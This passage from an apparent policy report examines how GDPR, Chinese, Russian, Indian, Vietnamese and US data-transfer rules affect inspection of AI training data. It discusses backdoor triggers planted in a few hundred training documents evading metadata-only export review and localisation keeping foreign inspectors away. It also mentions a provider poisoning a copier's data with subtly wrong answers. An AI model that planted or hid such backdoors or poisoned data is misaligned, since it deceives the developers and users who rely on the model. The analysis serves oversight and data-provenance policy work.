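The supervisory authority has the most useful right in the table, but it covers only data transferred under the clauses and exists to check whether the importer is following them. An authority could reasonably ask where the developer stores the French archive, who has access to it and whether the developer has deleted it on time. If somebody had tampered with the archive, the authority might also be able to ask about that, because the importer must protect the data against unlawful alteration. The authority could not use the clauses to search the 8 billion crawled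 pages for planted documents. The right also depends on the importer's cooperation, because the promise is contractual and the company is abroad. If the developer refuses, the authority's most practical response is to order the European exporter to stop sending data.

There is also some doubt about which companies can use the clauses. The Commission's 2021 decision approving them excludes importers whose processing the GDPR already covers, and a Californian developer that offers a chatbot in Europe may well be one. The Commission announced in 2024 that it would prepare separate clauses for such importers.

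### Binding corporate rules

A multinational group can instead adopt binding corporate rules, an internal code on personal data that a supervisory authority must approve. The Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* explains that these rules can also cover businesses in a joint venture or franchise. The EDPB adopted final recommendations on the version for processors in November 2026.

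Article 47 of the GDPR requires binding corporate rules to provide for data protection audits, and the supervisory authority can ask for the results. For an AI developer, the audits would cover the 200 million chats that reach California from Ireland. The group's own staff may carry out the audits, so the authority may be reading the company's assessment of its own compliance. The rules would not cover the 250 million licensed documents, because the suppliers do not belong to the group.

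### Ireland's decisions against Meta and TikTok

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Data Protection Commission, the Irish supervisory authority, has decided the two most important cases on transfers.

In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion over Facebook's transfers to the United States. Meta had kept sending Europeans' data after *Schrems II* under the standard clauses, with extra measures of its own. The Irish authority found that these did not deal with the risks the Court had identified in American surveillance law. It had originally proposed no fine, but other European authorities objected and the EDPB instructed it to impose one. It also gave Meta five months to stop new transfers and six months to stop unlawfully processing the data already in the United States, including storing it there. Two months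 after the decision, the European Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework, which allowed Meta to continue its transfers. Meta brought legal challenges in Ireland and at the EU's General Court.

In May 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million: €485 million for transferring European users' data to China and €45 million for failing to tell users about the transfers properly. TikTok kept the data on servers outside China, but staff in China could open it remotely. The authority treated that access as a transfer, in line with the EDPB's test, and found that TikTok had not shown that the data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese laws on counter-terrorism, espionage and intelligence that differed materially from EU standards. The authority ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply within six months.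 TikTok appealed, and by the end of 2025 the Irish High Court had paused the order until it could rule.

The TikTok decision matters to AI developers because labelling and testing often involve staff in several countries. A developer that stores European users' chats in Dublin may still export them if a separate company in its group opens them from Beijing.

The case also suggests how much an authority relies on what a company tells it. The inquiry began in September 2021, and TikTok said throughout that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 the company told the authority that it had found some there, which more than three years of investigation had not uncovered. The authority opened a second inquiry that July. A foreign training set would be even harder to check, since an inspector would need to know what the documents contained as well as where they were.

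### If the Court annuls the American decision

Suppose the Californian developer belongs to the Data Privacy Framework and relies on it for all 455 million exported documents, and the Court of Justice then annuls the adequacy decision behind it. The Court allowed no grace period when it annulled the Privacy Shield in 2020, so new transfers would need another ground at once. The developer would have to sign clauses with its Irish subsidiary and with every European publisher, broker and staffing agency that supplies it. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to put clauses or corporate rules in place beforehand, and the law firm Skadden also suggests reviewing fallback arrangements (Zivkovic, Aleksiev and Holmstrand, 2026, *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*).

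The clauses might not be enough, depending on the Court's reasons. As Klingvall argues, they could well survive if the Court objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, because they rely on European authorities for supervision. Wilson Sonsini is more cautious, because many exporters assumed an independent FTC when they wrote their impact assessments. If the Court objected to American surveillance or to the Data Protection Review Court, the same fault would affect the clauses, as it did in Meta's case. Encryption would not help much, because a developer cannot train a model on text its computers cannot read. Explicit consent from users is another possible ground, but users can withdraw it, even after the developer has finished training.

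The data already in California would be a bigger problem. If the Irish authority made an order like its one against Meta, the developer would have to stop storing the 200 million chats that came through its subsidiary, by deleting them or moving them back to Europe. It would first have to find them, and if it had merged them into one pool and discarded the record of where each document came from, it might have to remove all 600 million user documents to be sure of removing the chats. Whether the order could extend to a model already trained on the chats would depend on whether the weights contain personal data.

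People might also claim damages. In January 2025 the General Court held the European Commission liable for a transfer to the United States through a "sign in with Facebook" button (Wery, 2025, *L'arroseur arrosé*). The transfer took place in 2022, after the Privacy Shield fell and before its successor was approved, and the Commission had no other safeguard in place. The claimant received €400. If a million of the developer's users each won that amount, the developer would owe €400 million, although each user would have to show harm.

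Annulment would not affect most of the corpus, because the 8 billion crawled pages probably had no exporter. It would matter for those pages only if the developer had become an exporter by storing them with an American cloud company in the framework.

Annulment of the framework could help inspectors. A company in the framework has to answer to European authorities only if it chose them as its complaints body or if the data concerns its employees. If the developer replaced its certification with the standard clauses, it would have to let a European authority audit the 250 million licensed documents and the 200 million chats, which the authority cannot audit under the framework today.

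## Data localisation and export screening in China and other countries

China requires its larger data exporters to wait for an official decision before any data leaves, whereas European exporters assess their own transfers. This makes Chinese export screening closer than anything in the GDPR to an inspection before training starts, although officials review a description of the data rather than the data itself.

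### Three ways out of China

The Chinese rules rest on the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and two statutes from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, enforces them. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems, must store personal information inside China, and so must companies that handle more of it than the CAC allows. To send personal information abroad, a company normally has to use one of three routes:

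- Security assessment. The company applies through the CAC's provincial office, and the national CAC decides. An approval lasts three years.
- Standard contract. The company and the foreign recipient sign terms that the CAC has written, and the company files the contract with the provincial office.
- Certification. An approved body examines how the company handles its exports and issues a certificate, also for three years.

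The company cannot choose freely among them. The current thresholds date from March 2024, and *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024) gives the full text in English.

| What a company exports in a calendar year | Route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None needed |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
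| Ordinary personal information of 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Any amount of "important data" | Security assessment |
| Any personal information, if the exporter runs critical infrastructure | Security assessment |

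Sensitive information includes health records, financial accounts, people's whereabouts and anything about a child under 14. The CAC counts people rather than documents, so a user with 5,000 chats counts once. The count resets every 1 January.

These limits are looser than the original ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), which set up the security assessment, required a company to get approval once it had exported 100,000 people's information since the start of the previous year. A company that held data on more than a million people needed approval for any export. The 2024 limits have not changed since. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) repeats them in its account of a penalty against the travel company Ctrip, whose Shanghai business had exported personal information without the required assessment. The fine of 10 million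 yuan (about $1.4 million) was the largest yet for an export violation, but the maximum for serious cases is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

Certification became available in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *China Clarifies Requirements on Personal Information Protection Certification* (2025) explains that the certifier reviews data flow diagrams and system lists, may visit the premises, and keeps supervising the company afterwards. The provincial office that receives a standard contract makes no visit. China had three certifiers by the end of 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration released list of professional certification bodies*. One of them belongs to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body above the CAC, so a foreign regulator would be unwise to treat its certificates as independent assessments.

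Some exports need none of the three routes. A company may send the personal information needed to book a customer's flight or deliver a parcel, and data from trade, academic cooperation or manufacturing may leave freely if it contains no personal information or important data. A company that collects personal information abroad and brings it to China for processing may also send it out again without approval, as long as nobody adds personal information or important data from China along the way. AI companies can use this exemption for data labelling. A Singaporean company could send its Indonesian users' chats to a labelling firm in Chengdu and get them back with labels, but the exemption would no longer apply if the firm added Chinese users' chats. To rely on it safely, the company needs records showing where each document in the returned set came from, which gives it a commercial reason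 to track provenance.

### Important data

CADE's *China releases updated guidelines on data outbound security management* describes important data as information that could threaten national security, the economy or public safety if misused. It need not be personal data. Because this definition could cover almost anything, the 2024 provisions require a company to treat data as important for export purposes only if the authorities have notified it or published the category. According to the CAC's answers in China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)*, a company faces no penalty for failing to report important data if its sector has no standard and the authorities have not notified it. Once the authorities identify its data as important, a company that continues to export it has two months to apply for an assessment.

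The published categories already cover some AI training data. For the car industry, the Beijing Municipal Government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) lists street images near military zones and government offices, traffic flows, and video of a car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates. A company training a self-driving system abroad on dashcam footage from Beijing would need approval for much of it.

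Personal information can also count as important data because of its volume. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports new Shanghai guidance under which important data may include a dataset on more than 10 million people, more than 1 million if the information is sensitive, or more than 100,000 if it includes details such as bank accounts or medical treatment.

Shanghai has also made exporting easier. China's free trade zones may publish "negative lists" of data that needs approval, and data not on the list may be exported without it. In April 2026 Shanghai extended its list from its free trade zone to the whole city. Shanghai's thresholds are also higher. According to Freshfields, a company there needs only to file a standard contract to export loyalty programme data on up to 10 million people. The national limit is 1 million, above which the export needs official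 approval.

By March 2025 the CAC had cleared 325 of the 509 items of important data that companies had submitted, or 63.9%. The screening is therefore a real constraint but falls well short of a ban. The figure does not account for companies that never applied because they expected a refusal.

### Exporting the chats of 1.2 million people

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants to send chat logs from 1.2 million users in China this year to a subsidiary in Malaysia, which will train a model on them. The logs are personal information because each belongs to a named account. The exemption for exports needed to fulfil a contract will not apply, because the chat service works without the next model. China Briefing infers that Ctrip's exports also went beyond what its customers' bookings required.

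The developer has to apply for a security assessment because the set covers more than a million people. Dropping 300,000 users to get under that limit would not help. The remaining 900,000 would qualify for a standard contract or certification only if fewer than 10,000 of them, about one in 90, had typed anything sensitive, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. Sending half the logs in December and half in January, after the count resets, has the same problem, and Arnold & Porter warns companies not to split their data to avoid the assessment.

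The developer would also be exporting the logs if it kept them in Hangzhou and let engineers in Malaysia open them. China Briefing's *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer* reports that the CAC's guide treats remote access from abroad as an export.

Before applying, the developer must tell its users about the transfer and obtain their separate consent, so the 1.2 million will shrink as some refuse. It then assesses the risks itself. An earlier official template, the Beijing Municipal Government's *数据出境风险自评估报告（模板）*, covers the purpose of the export, the scale and sensitivity of the data, the data centres that will hold it before and after export, the network links, and anyone abroad to whom the recipient will pass it on. The developer must also consider whether someone could tamper with the data during or after export. This is the closest these rules come to addressing data poisoning, and they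 do not require the developer to check for tampering before export. The CAC has 45 working days from accepting the application to decide, and longer in complicated cases.

Under the current application guide, applicants submit only metadata, such as the data's type and scale, and not the raw data, according to legal commentary republished on Mondaq. The CAC would learn that 1.2 million people's chats were going to a particular building in Malaysia, but its officials would probably not read any of them. If someone had planted a backdoor trigger in a few hundred of the logs, those logs would pass with the rest.

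### Training where the chips are

American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, which gives Chinese developers a strong reason to train models abroad. In late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report. They usually leased the computers from non-Chinese owners. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so developers adjust models on Chinese clients' data within China.

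The insiders overstated the law, since a company can apply for approval to export data. The developers probably find the approval process too slow or too uncertain to plan a training schedule around. In practice, one model's training data is split between two countries, with the general material abroad and the clients' material in China.

None of the exemptions in China's 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows explicitly covers information that people have already published. Any large crawl of Chinese web pages will name well over a million people, so on a literal reading, a company that gathers such a crawl in China needs a security assessment before training on it in Malaysia. If an overseas subsidiary runs the crawler instead, the company can argue that it never collected the data in China. As under the GDPR, whether the rules apply depends on how the developer arranges its crawling.

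*Chinese Company Trains AI Model In Malaysia To Evade US Ban* (Chee, 2025) summarises a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report on a Chinese company that moved its training data by suitcase. In early March, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The company had rented 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the parameters of the finished model.

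Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* puts the total at 4.8 petabytes, treating 80 terabytes as the contents of each drive. Chee's total of 80 terabytes must be right, because the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than half that much. Spread over 60 drives, 80 terabytes comes to an ordinary 1.3 terabytes each.

The smaller figure is still a lot of training data. At the average document size in Olmo 3's text pool, the whole hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents would take up about 38 terabytes and fit in two of the four suitcases. A border officer who opened one would see hard drives, but could not tell whether they held a film archive or a million medical records.

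Chee reports that the engineers carried the data by plane because sending it over the internet could take months. At 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days to send, but on a dedicated line a hundred times faster it would take less than a day. Tom's Hardware gives a more convincing reason, that a quicker transfer might have attracted attention. It also reports that the engineers divided the drives among themselves to avoid alarming Malaysian customs.

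Nobody has shown that the flight broke any law. It is unclear whether the drives held personal information or whether the company had sought approval in China, and spreadsheets about machinery might not have needed it. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking for breaches of domestic law, but added that servers with AI chips are not controlled goods there and that data centres make their own commercial decisions (Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025)). China's export rules cover data carried on a hard drive as well as data sent over a network, since they depend on what the company provides abroad. However, if a company carries data out on drives without applying, the CAC has no network traffic from which to detect the transfer.

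China has since tightened the law on this kind of travel. China Briefing's *What China's New ODI Regulation Mean for Multinationals* (2026) describes a regulation on overseas investment, in force since July 2026, that forbids Chinese investors to move export-restricted technology or related data abroad by posting staff there, running training courses or giving technical guidance. The regulation will not help airport officers recognise restricted datasets. Buza and Taha (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that China consulted in October on adding 23 AI technologies to its export controls, so the regulation may soon cover more of the AI industry.

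The episode suggests that a good time to inspect a dataset is just before it is exported. The engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data because large changes would be difficult to make abroad, so the dataset that left Beijing was close to final, and it was in one place. A computer reading each drive at 200 megabytes per second could compute a cryptographic hash of one in about two hours, or of all 60 in the same time if it had enough ports. An export authority could require a commitment to these hashes as a condition of approval, and an inspector in Malaysia could then confirm that the drives in the data centre matched those that had left. The Chinese assessment does not require such a commitment.

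### Russia, India and Vietnam

Since September 2015, Russia has required companies that collect its citizens' personal data to record and store it in a database inside the country. An amendment in force since July 2025 bans the use of foreign databases at the point of collection. A company may then send a copy abroad after notifying the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, which can forbid the export. Russia blocked the networking site LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying with the storage requirement.

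A chatbot company with Russian users would therefore write their chats to a Russian server and copy them to its training site. An inspector could compare the training copy with the original to help detect tampering, but the comparison would be worthless if the Russian state had altered the original.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, by contrast, lets personal data go anywhere unless the government restricts it. Rules issued in November 2025 let the government set conditions on making exported data available to foreign states and bodies they control. On a committee's advice, the government can also require "significant data fiduciaries", the large or sensitive holders that it designates, to keep specified personal data in India, along with traffic data about its movements. The rules gave companies 18 months to prepare for these provisions.

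The Indian act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so it does not apply when a crawler copies an Indian user's own forum posts for training. It also lifts the transfer restrictions when an Indian firm processes foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client, which suits India's large data-labelling industry. China has a similar exemption for data collected abroad.

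Vietnam's system resembles China's. Under its Law on Data, in force since July 2025, a company needs government approval to export "core data" and must file an impact assessment to export "important data". Freshfields counts 26 official types of core data and 43 of important data. It finds some of them very broad, such as "data on organizations and citizens that has not been made public", which, taken literally, would cover every private chat in a training set. A separate law on personal data, in force since January 2026, requires an impact assessment within 60 days after a transfer begins, so a developer may finish training before the assessment is due. According to Buza and Taha, the government introduced a draft Data Security Law in October 2026 that sets different transfer rules for different tiers of data.

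### Who can inspect data that stays put

Data localisation makes inspection easier for the country where the data is stored. If chats sit on a server in Shanghai, Chinese officials can visit the building, question the staff and seize the disks without a foreign court's help. They will also know whom to contact, because any company handling more than a million people's information must appoint a responsible officer and register that person with the provincial CAC (Arnold & Porter, 2026). A European authority with a contractual right to audit a company in California has less direct access.

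Outsiders have more difficulty than the Chinese government in getting access to data held in China. A foreign regulator cannot send inspectors there on its own authority, and Chinese law also limits what a company may hand over to foreign regulators.

Data localisation matters for any developer that trains on data from several countries. Suppose that 90 million of the 600 million user documents in the invented 10-billion-document corpus come from countries that do not let them leave. The developer trains its model on everything else at its main site, copies the weights to a data centre in each of those countries, and continues the training there. An inspector at the main site can examine 9.91 billion documents, or 99.1% of the corpus, but the other 90 million could still contain a backdoor, which may take only a few documents. Each local authority sees only its own share of the documents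 and does not know what the model learned before it arrived.

Splitting the data by country also makes patterns harder to find. If an attacker plants the same odd phrase in Vietnamese and Chinese chats, someone searching both sets might notice it, but an inspector who can search only one may see a few strange messages and move on. The local authorities could share their findings, but these laws don't require them to.

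### The case for and against localisation

Governments that localise data usually cite security. In *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the CAC argues that its rules cover only important data and personal information and leave room for exports with a legitimate business purpose. The security argument is reasonable for some data. A foreign military could learn a lot from millions of dashcam images of the roads around a base, and nobody can recall the images once they leave the country. The argument is weaker when the concern is theft, since hackers can also break into domestic servers and insiders can walk out with a hard drive.

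The stronger argument for localisation is that it helps enforcement. If the law had required TikTok to keep European data in Ireland, the Irish investigators could at least have inspected the machines instead of relying on what the company told them. But they would also have needed to check who was logging in from China. A country can also get access to data without localisation, as New Zealand does with business records, as long as the company and the government of the country where it stores the records cooperate.

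Critics object first to the cost. Companies have to build or rent data centres in each country, an expense that even the Beijing-based World Internet Conference notes in its study of Asia-Pacific data flows, *APEC经济体间数据跨境流动机制研究报告*. The joint study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization simulated every country closing its borders to data completely, and put the loss at roughly 5% of global output. No country is proposing that, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

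The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the best AI systems need borderless access to data and that competition to build them is driving countries' rules apart. China's experience only partly supports this. Alibaba and ByteDance ranked among the leading developers in 2025 while keeping clients' private data at home, perhaps because training sets are mostly public web text, which they could take abroad. Localisation is likely to do more damage in fields like medicine, where most of the useful data is private and no single country has enough cases of a rare disease. Localisation rules are common in such fields, and not only in authoritarian states. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU's health data law contains localisation requirements, and Cullen International, a regulatory consultancy, found that of 14 jurisdictions it compared, eight had adopted or proposed transfer rules for health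 data and nine had rules for financial data.

The other objection is that a state that can inspect data can also use it. If a privacy regulator can access a server, the police and intelligence services usually can too, and users in China or Russia have no independent authority to complain to. The state may also be a suspect when training data is poisoned. A government that wanted a backdoor in a widely used model could add documents to the training data it controls, and its localisation law would keep foreign inspectors away from that data.

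## American limits on sales of sensitive data and on copying model outputs

The United States has no general privacy law that restricts exports of personal data. Since April 2025, however, a Justice Department rule has limited the access that American companies may give six foreign governments, and people and companies tied to them, to large collections of sensitive data about Americans. The department's *Data Security* page calls these limits "effectively export controls". American companies decide for themselves whether a deal is lawful, and the department reviews a deal in advance only if a company asks for an opinion or a licence. In China, by contrast, officials assess large exports before the data leaves.

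President Biden ordered the rule in February 2024, partly because of AI. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule* warns that hostile governments increasingly use bulk personal data to develop AI, which helps them pick out people to spy on or blackmail.

### Countries of concern and covered persons

The six "countries of concern" are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Department of Justice's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* extends the limits to "covered persons". These include foreign companies that are headquartered in one of the six countries, or at least half owned by such countries or other covered persons. They also include foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries, or who work for its government or for a covered company. The Attorney General can add others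 by name.

Whether someone is a covered person depends more on residence and employer than on citizenship. A Russian living in Spain is normally not a covered person, but a Spanish engineer in Madrid who works for a company based in Shenzhen is. Anyone inside the United States counts as a US person, and so does the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. The rule does not restrict domestic sales, so a data broker in Texas can sell health records to that subsidiary, but the subsidiary may not sell or license them to its parent.

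### How much data counts as bulk

The limits apply once a company has given the same foreign party access to more than a certain amount of data within 12 months.

| Type of data | Bulk means data on more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 US persons |
| Three related kinds of biological data (on gene regulation, proteins and RNA) | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 US persons |
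| Precise location, to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 US devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 US persons |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 US persons |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 US persons |

If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest threshold among them applies. Suppose a developer's chat logs contain health details about 4,000 Americans and the precise location of 1,500 phones. The health details alone would fall below their threshold, but the locations make the whole set bulk data. Splitting an export around New Year might keep it below a threshold under China's annual count, but it would not help under the American rule, which counts data over the preceding 12 months.

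No minimum amount applies to "government-related data", which means precise locations at listed sensitive sites and personal data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff.

Anonymised and encrypted data also counts towards the thresholds, whereas properly anonymised data falls outside the GDPR. In the preamble to the rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the Department of Justice argues that a foreign government with enough other data could identify the people in anonymised data. The department also refused to make an exception for people who consent because, in its view, individual choices to share data had helped create the security risk.

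The rule excludes data lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media, so it does not cover the 8 billion crawled pages in the hypothetical corpus. It also exempts "informational materials" such as publications, films and photographs, which should let an American newspaper license its archive to a developer in Beijing. This exemption does not cover a dataset compiled to a buyer's specification, so if the Beijing developer ordered 20,000 patient histories in a particular format, the sale would be illegal.

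The remaining documents are mainly the 600 million user documents and some of the 1 billion licensed ones. These two sources make up 16% of the corpus, but the Californian developer would have to comply only if it gave a covered person access to them.

### Prohibited and restricted transactions

The rule bans data brokerage with covered persons. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing it, or making a similar commercial deal when the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people it describes. The rule also bans any covered deal that gives covered persons access to bulk genomic data or related biological data.

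Hiring a covered person, buying services from one and accepting a substantial investment from one are "restricted" if they involve access to other bulk data. A company may do these things only if it meets security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

American rules on employees are stricter than Europe's, under which an employee's log-in to the employer's database from abroad can fall outside the definition of a transfer. The Justice Department treats access as equivalent to export, so if a Californian developer employs an engineer who lives in Shanghai and can open bulk data on American users, the employment itself is a restricted transaction.

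Data labelling is harder still. Suppose the developer hires a firm in Chengdu to label chats in which 12,000 Americans discuss their health. The security requirements are meant to reduce the risk that the firm gains access to the data, but its staff must read the chats to label them. The law firm Paul Weiss notes in *DOJ Issues Final Rule* that the requirements may make some restricted deals unworkable and so effectively ban them.

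The developer could instead hire a firm in Singapore. If that firm then gave the work to people in Chengdu without the developer's knowledge or direction, neither contract would be restricted. The rule forbids arrangements designed to evade it, and "knowingly" includes what a company reasonably should have known, so the developer could not protect itself by not asking. Still, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer had reason to be suspicious.

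An American company that sells bulk data to a buyer in any other foreign country must forbid the buyer by contract to resell it to a covered person, and must report known or suspected breaches within 14 days. It must also report any offer of a prohibited data sale that it turns down, within the same 14 days. The department could learn from those reports who is trying to buy Americans' data for AI training.

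All of this concerns data leaving American hands. The department decided that an American who obtains data from a covered person "ordinarily does not present the national security concerns" behind the rule. That is reasonable if the worry is espionage, but the danger of data poisoning comes from the data Americans receive. The Californian developer could buy 10 million documents from a broker in Shenzhen without triggering any of the rule's duties.

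### AI training in the rule's examples

The rule deals with AI in its worked examples, which illustrate the text but do not change its meaning. Several concern training data:

- An American company runs self-driving cars and sells their location data to its parent in a country of concern, which wants it for AI development. The sale is prohibited.
- An American company scrapes public photos from social media and derives face scans from them to train facial recognition software. Hiring a project manager who lives in a country of concern to run the database is a restricted transaction.
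- A financial company hires a data scientist in a country of concern to build an AI assistant, with the power to download customers' financial records in bulk. That is also restricted.

The face scans show the limits of the exemption for public data, because the company used public photos to create biometric identifiers that were not public.

In another example, a model is a way of exporting its training data. The American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health data. The chatbot can reproduce some of that data when prompted, though this is not its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. A subscription does not necessarily give access to the training data, but the subsidiary knows, or should know, that a subscriber could extract it. The subscription is therefore a prohibited data sale.

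The department added a related example to the final version, in which an American gambling company has trained an algorithm on its users' identifiers, and the algorithm may reveal them. The American subsidiary of a company in a country of concern licenses the algorithm from the gambling company. This counts as evasion because the subsidiary's purpose is to get the identifiers for its parent.

Under both American and European law, it therefore matters whether somebody could get personal data out of a model. The European test depends on how likely that is, while the American one depends on what the company knew or should have known. Both give developers a reason to test how much their models have memorised. The chatbot example leaves unclear how much a model must be able to reveal for the American rule to apply. If a model was trained on a million patients' records and can reproduce 50 of them,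 a court would have to decide whether its users have access to bulk data.

The rule also leaves a gap for free downloads, because it covers commercial deals, in which one side gives payment or something else of value. A company that published the same chatbot's weights for free would seem to fall outside the ban on data sales, even though anyone in China could then extract the same records.

### Records and audits

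A company that engages in restricted transactions must run a compliance programme. It has to log the types and volumes of data, the identity and ownership of the other parties, the intended use and the method of transfer. An officer or responsible employee must certify the programme every year. Companies must keep records of any transaction under the rule for at least 10 years.

They must also commission an audit for every calendar year in which they have restricted transactions, a duty that began on 6 October 2025. The auditor must be competent and independent and cannot be a covered person, but Paul Weiss notes that the auditor may be someone inside the company. The audit covers the previous 12 months and examines the transactions, the compliance programme, the records and the security measures.

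The auditor gives the report to the company, which keeps it for 10 years and has no general duty to send it to the government. Companies at least 25% owned by covered persons must file annual reports on restricted cloud-computing deals, but these are not audits. The rule does not give foreign regulators or the people whose data is involved a right to see an audit report.

The Justice Department can, however, demand the report and any other information about a transaction under the rule. It can require answers under oath, hold hearings and issue subpoenas before, during or after the transaction. Its definition of "document" includes anything stored in a medium from which somebody can obtain information, so it would probably cover the dataset itself. For the data the rule covers, this power is stronger than the audit right that standard contractual clauses give European authorities, because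 it does not depend on a contract and the company is normally within reach of American courts.

An inspector would learn little about provenance or poisoning from the audits. The company must record where its data is going, who will receive it and why, but not where it came from. An auditor would have to report some kinds of tampering, because "access" under the rule includes the ability to edit or alter data, and the report must describe any failure of the security measures. If a contractor in Chengdu got round the controls and rewrote some of the chats, that should appear in the report. But the auditor would not have to compare the chats with the originals, or report changes made by an employee in California.

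### Enforcement since 2025

The law firm White & Case (2026) reminded companies in August that every part of the rule had been in force since October 2025. A copy of the department's programme page archived in May 2026 listed no amendment after a correction in April 2025. The department does not appear to have announced a penalty under the rule since. The maximum civil penalty is $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

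Some evidence suggests that prosecutors would have cases to look at. Lawfare, a site on national security law, reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, found 33 data brokers that had told California they sold data to, or shared it with, "foreign actors" tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These disclosures, made on a compulsory annual form covering 2025, do not prove that the brokers broke the federal rule, because some of the deals may have been too small, involved less sensitive data or taken place before April. But this simple form produced a list of companies worth investigating, and the federal rule does not require such a form from every broker.

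### Distillation as a data flow

The model-generated text in the invented corpus, 3.5% of the total, can cross a border as replies from an online service, without anyone sending a dataset. A developer in Beijing can open an account with an American AI company, use a program to send thousands of questions, save the answers as a dataset and train its own model on them.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying the outputs of American AI models on an industrial scale, a practice called distillation. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the campaigns had begun by late 2024. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the companies used billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, and quotes the agencies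 as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy. The advisory lists the American models each company targeted and explains how the company disguised its requests (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware.

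The accusation had been made before. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar complaints early in 2026, as did the White House in April (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Much of the evidence is presumably in the American companies' account records, which outsiders cannot check.

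After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry denied the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation. China's embassy in Washington had already denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

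The ministry is right that the technique is common. OpenAI itself trained GPT-6 Astra partly on other models' outputs. The dispute is about whether the Chinese companies had permission and whether they hid who they were.

Copying model outputs involves little data. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 10 billion tokens come to 40 gigabytes. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia carried 2,000 times as much. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer 40 gigabytes in under an hour, although the models would take longer to generate the text. The collection can still be useful because a stronger model generated every answer and the copier chose every question.

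Data export rules rarely apply to the copying of model outputs. The Justice Department's rule protects information about Americans, so it does not cover a worked proof or a piece of code. Its definition of sensitive personal data expressly excludes trade secrets that do not relate to an individual, which is what the American companies say they are losing. The rule would apply only if the model could reproduce bulk personal data, as in the chatbot example. The GDPR rarely applies either, since few outputs concern real people. China's rules restrict what leaves the country, so they might cover a prompt that contained Chinese users' details, but not the model's answer.

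An American provider can close suspicious accounts if it recognises them. A bipartisan bill introduced in October 2026 would have the government write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The State Department has told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments. None of these measures would give an inspector access to a Chinese company's training data.

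Distillation also makes it harder to establish where training data came from. The provider's logs may be the best record, since they can show each question, answer, account and time. A copier who broke the provider's terms has a strong reason to leave the source out of its own records. An inspector could compare the two sets of records only if the companies in both countries cooperated. A provider that recognised a copier could also poison the copier's training data by returning subtly wrong answers.

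### The rule on remote use of chips

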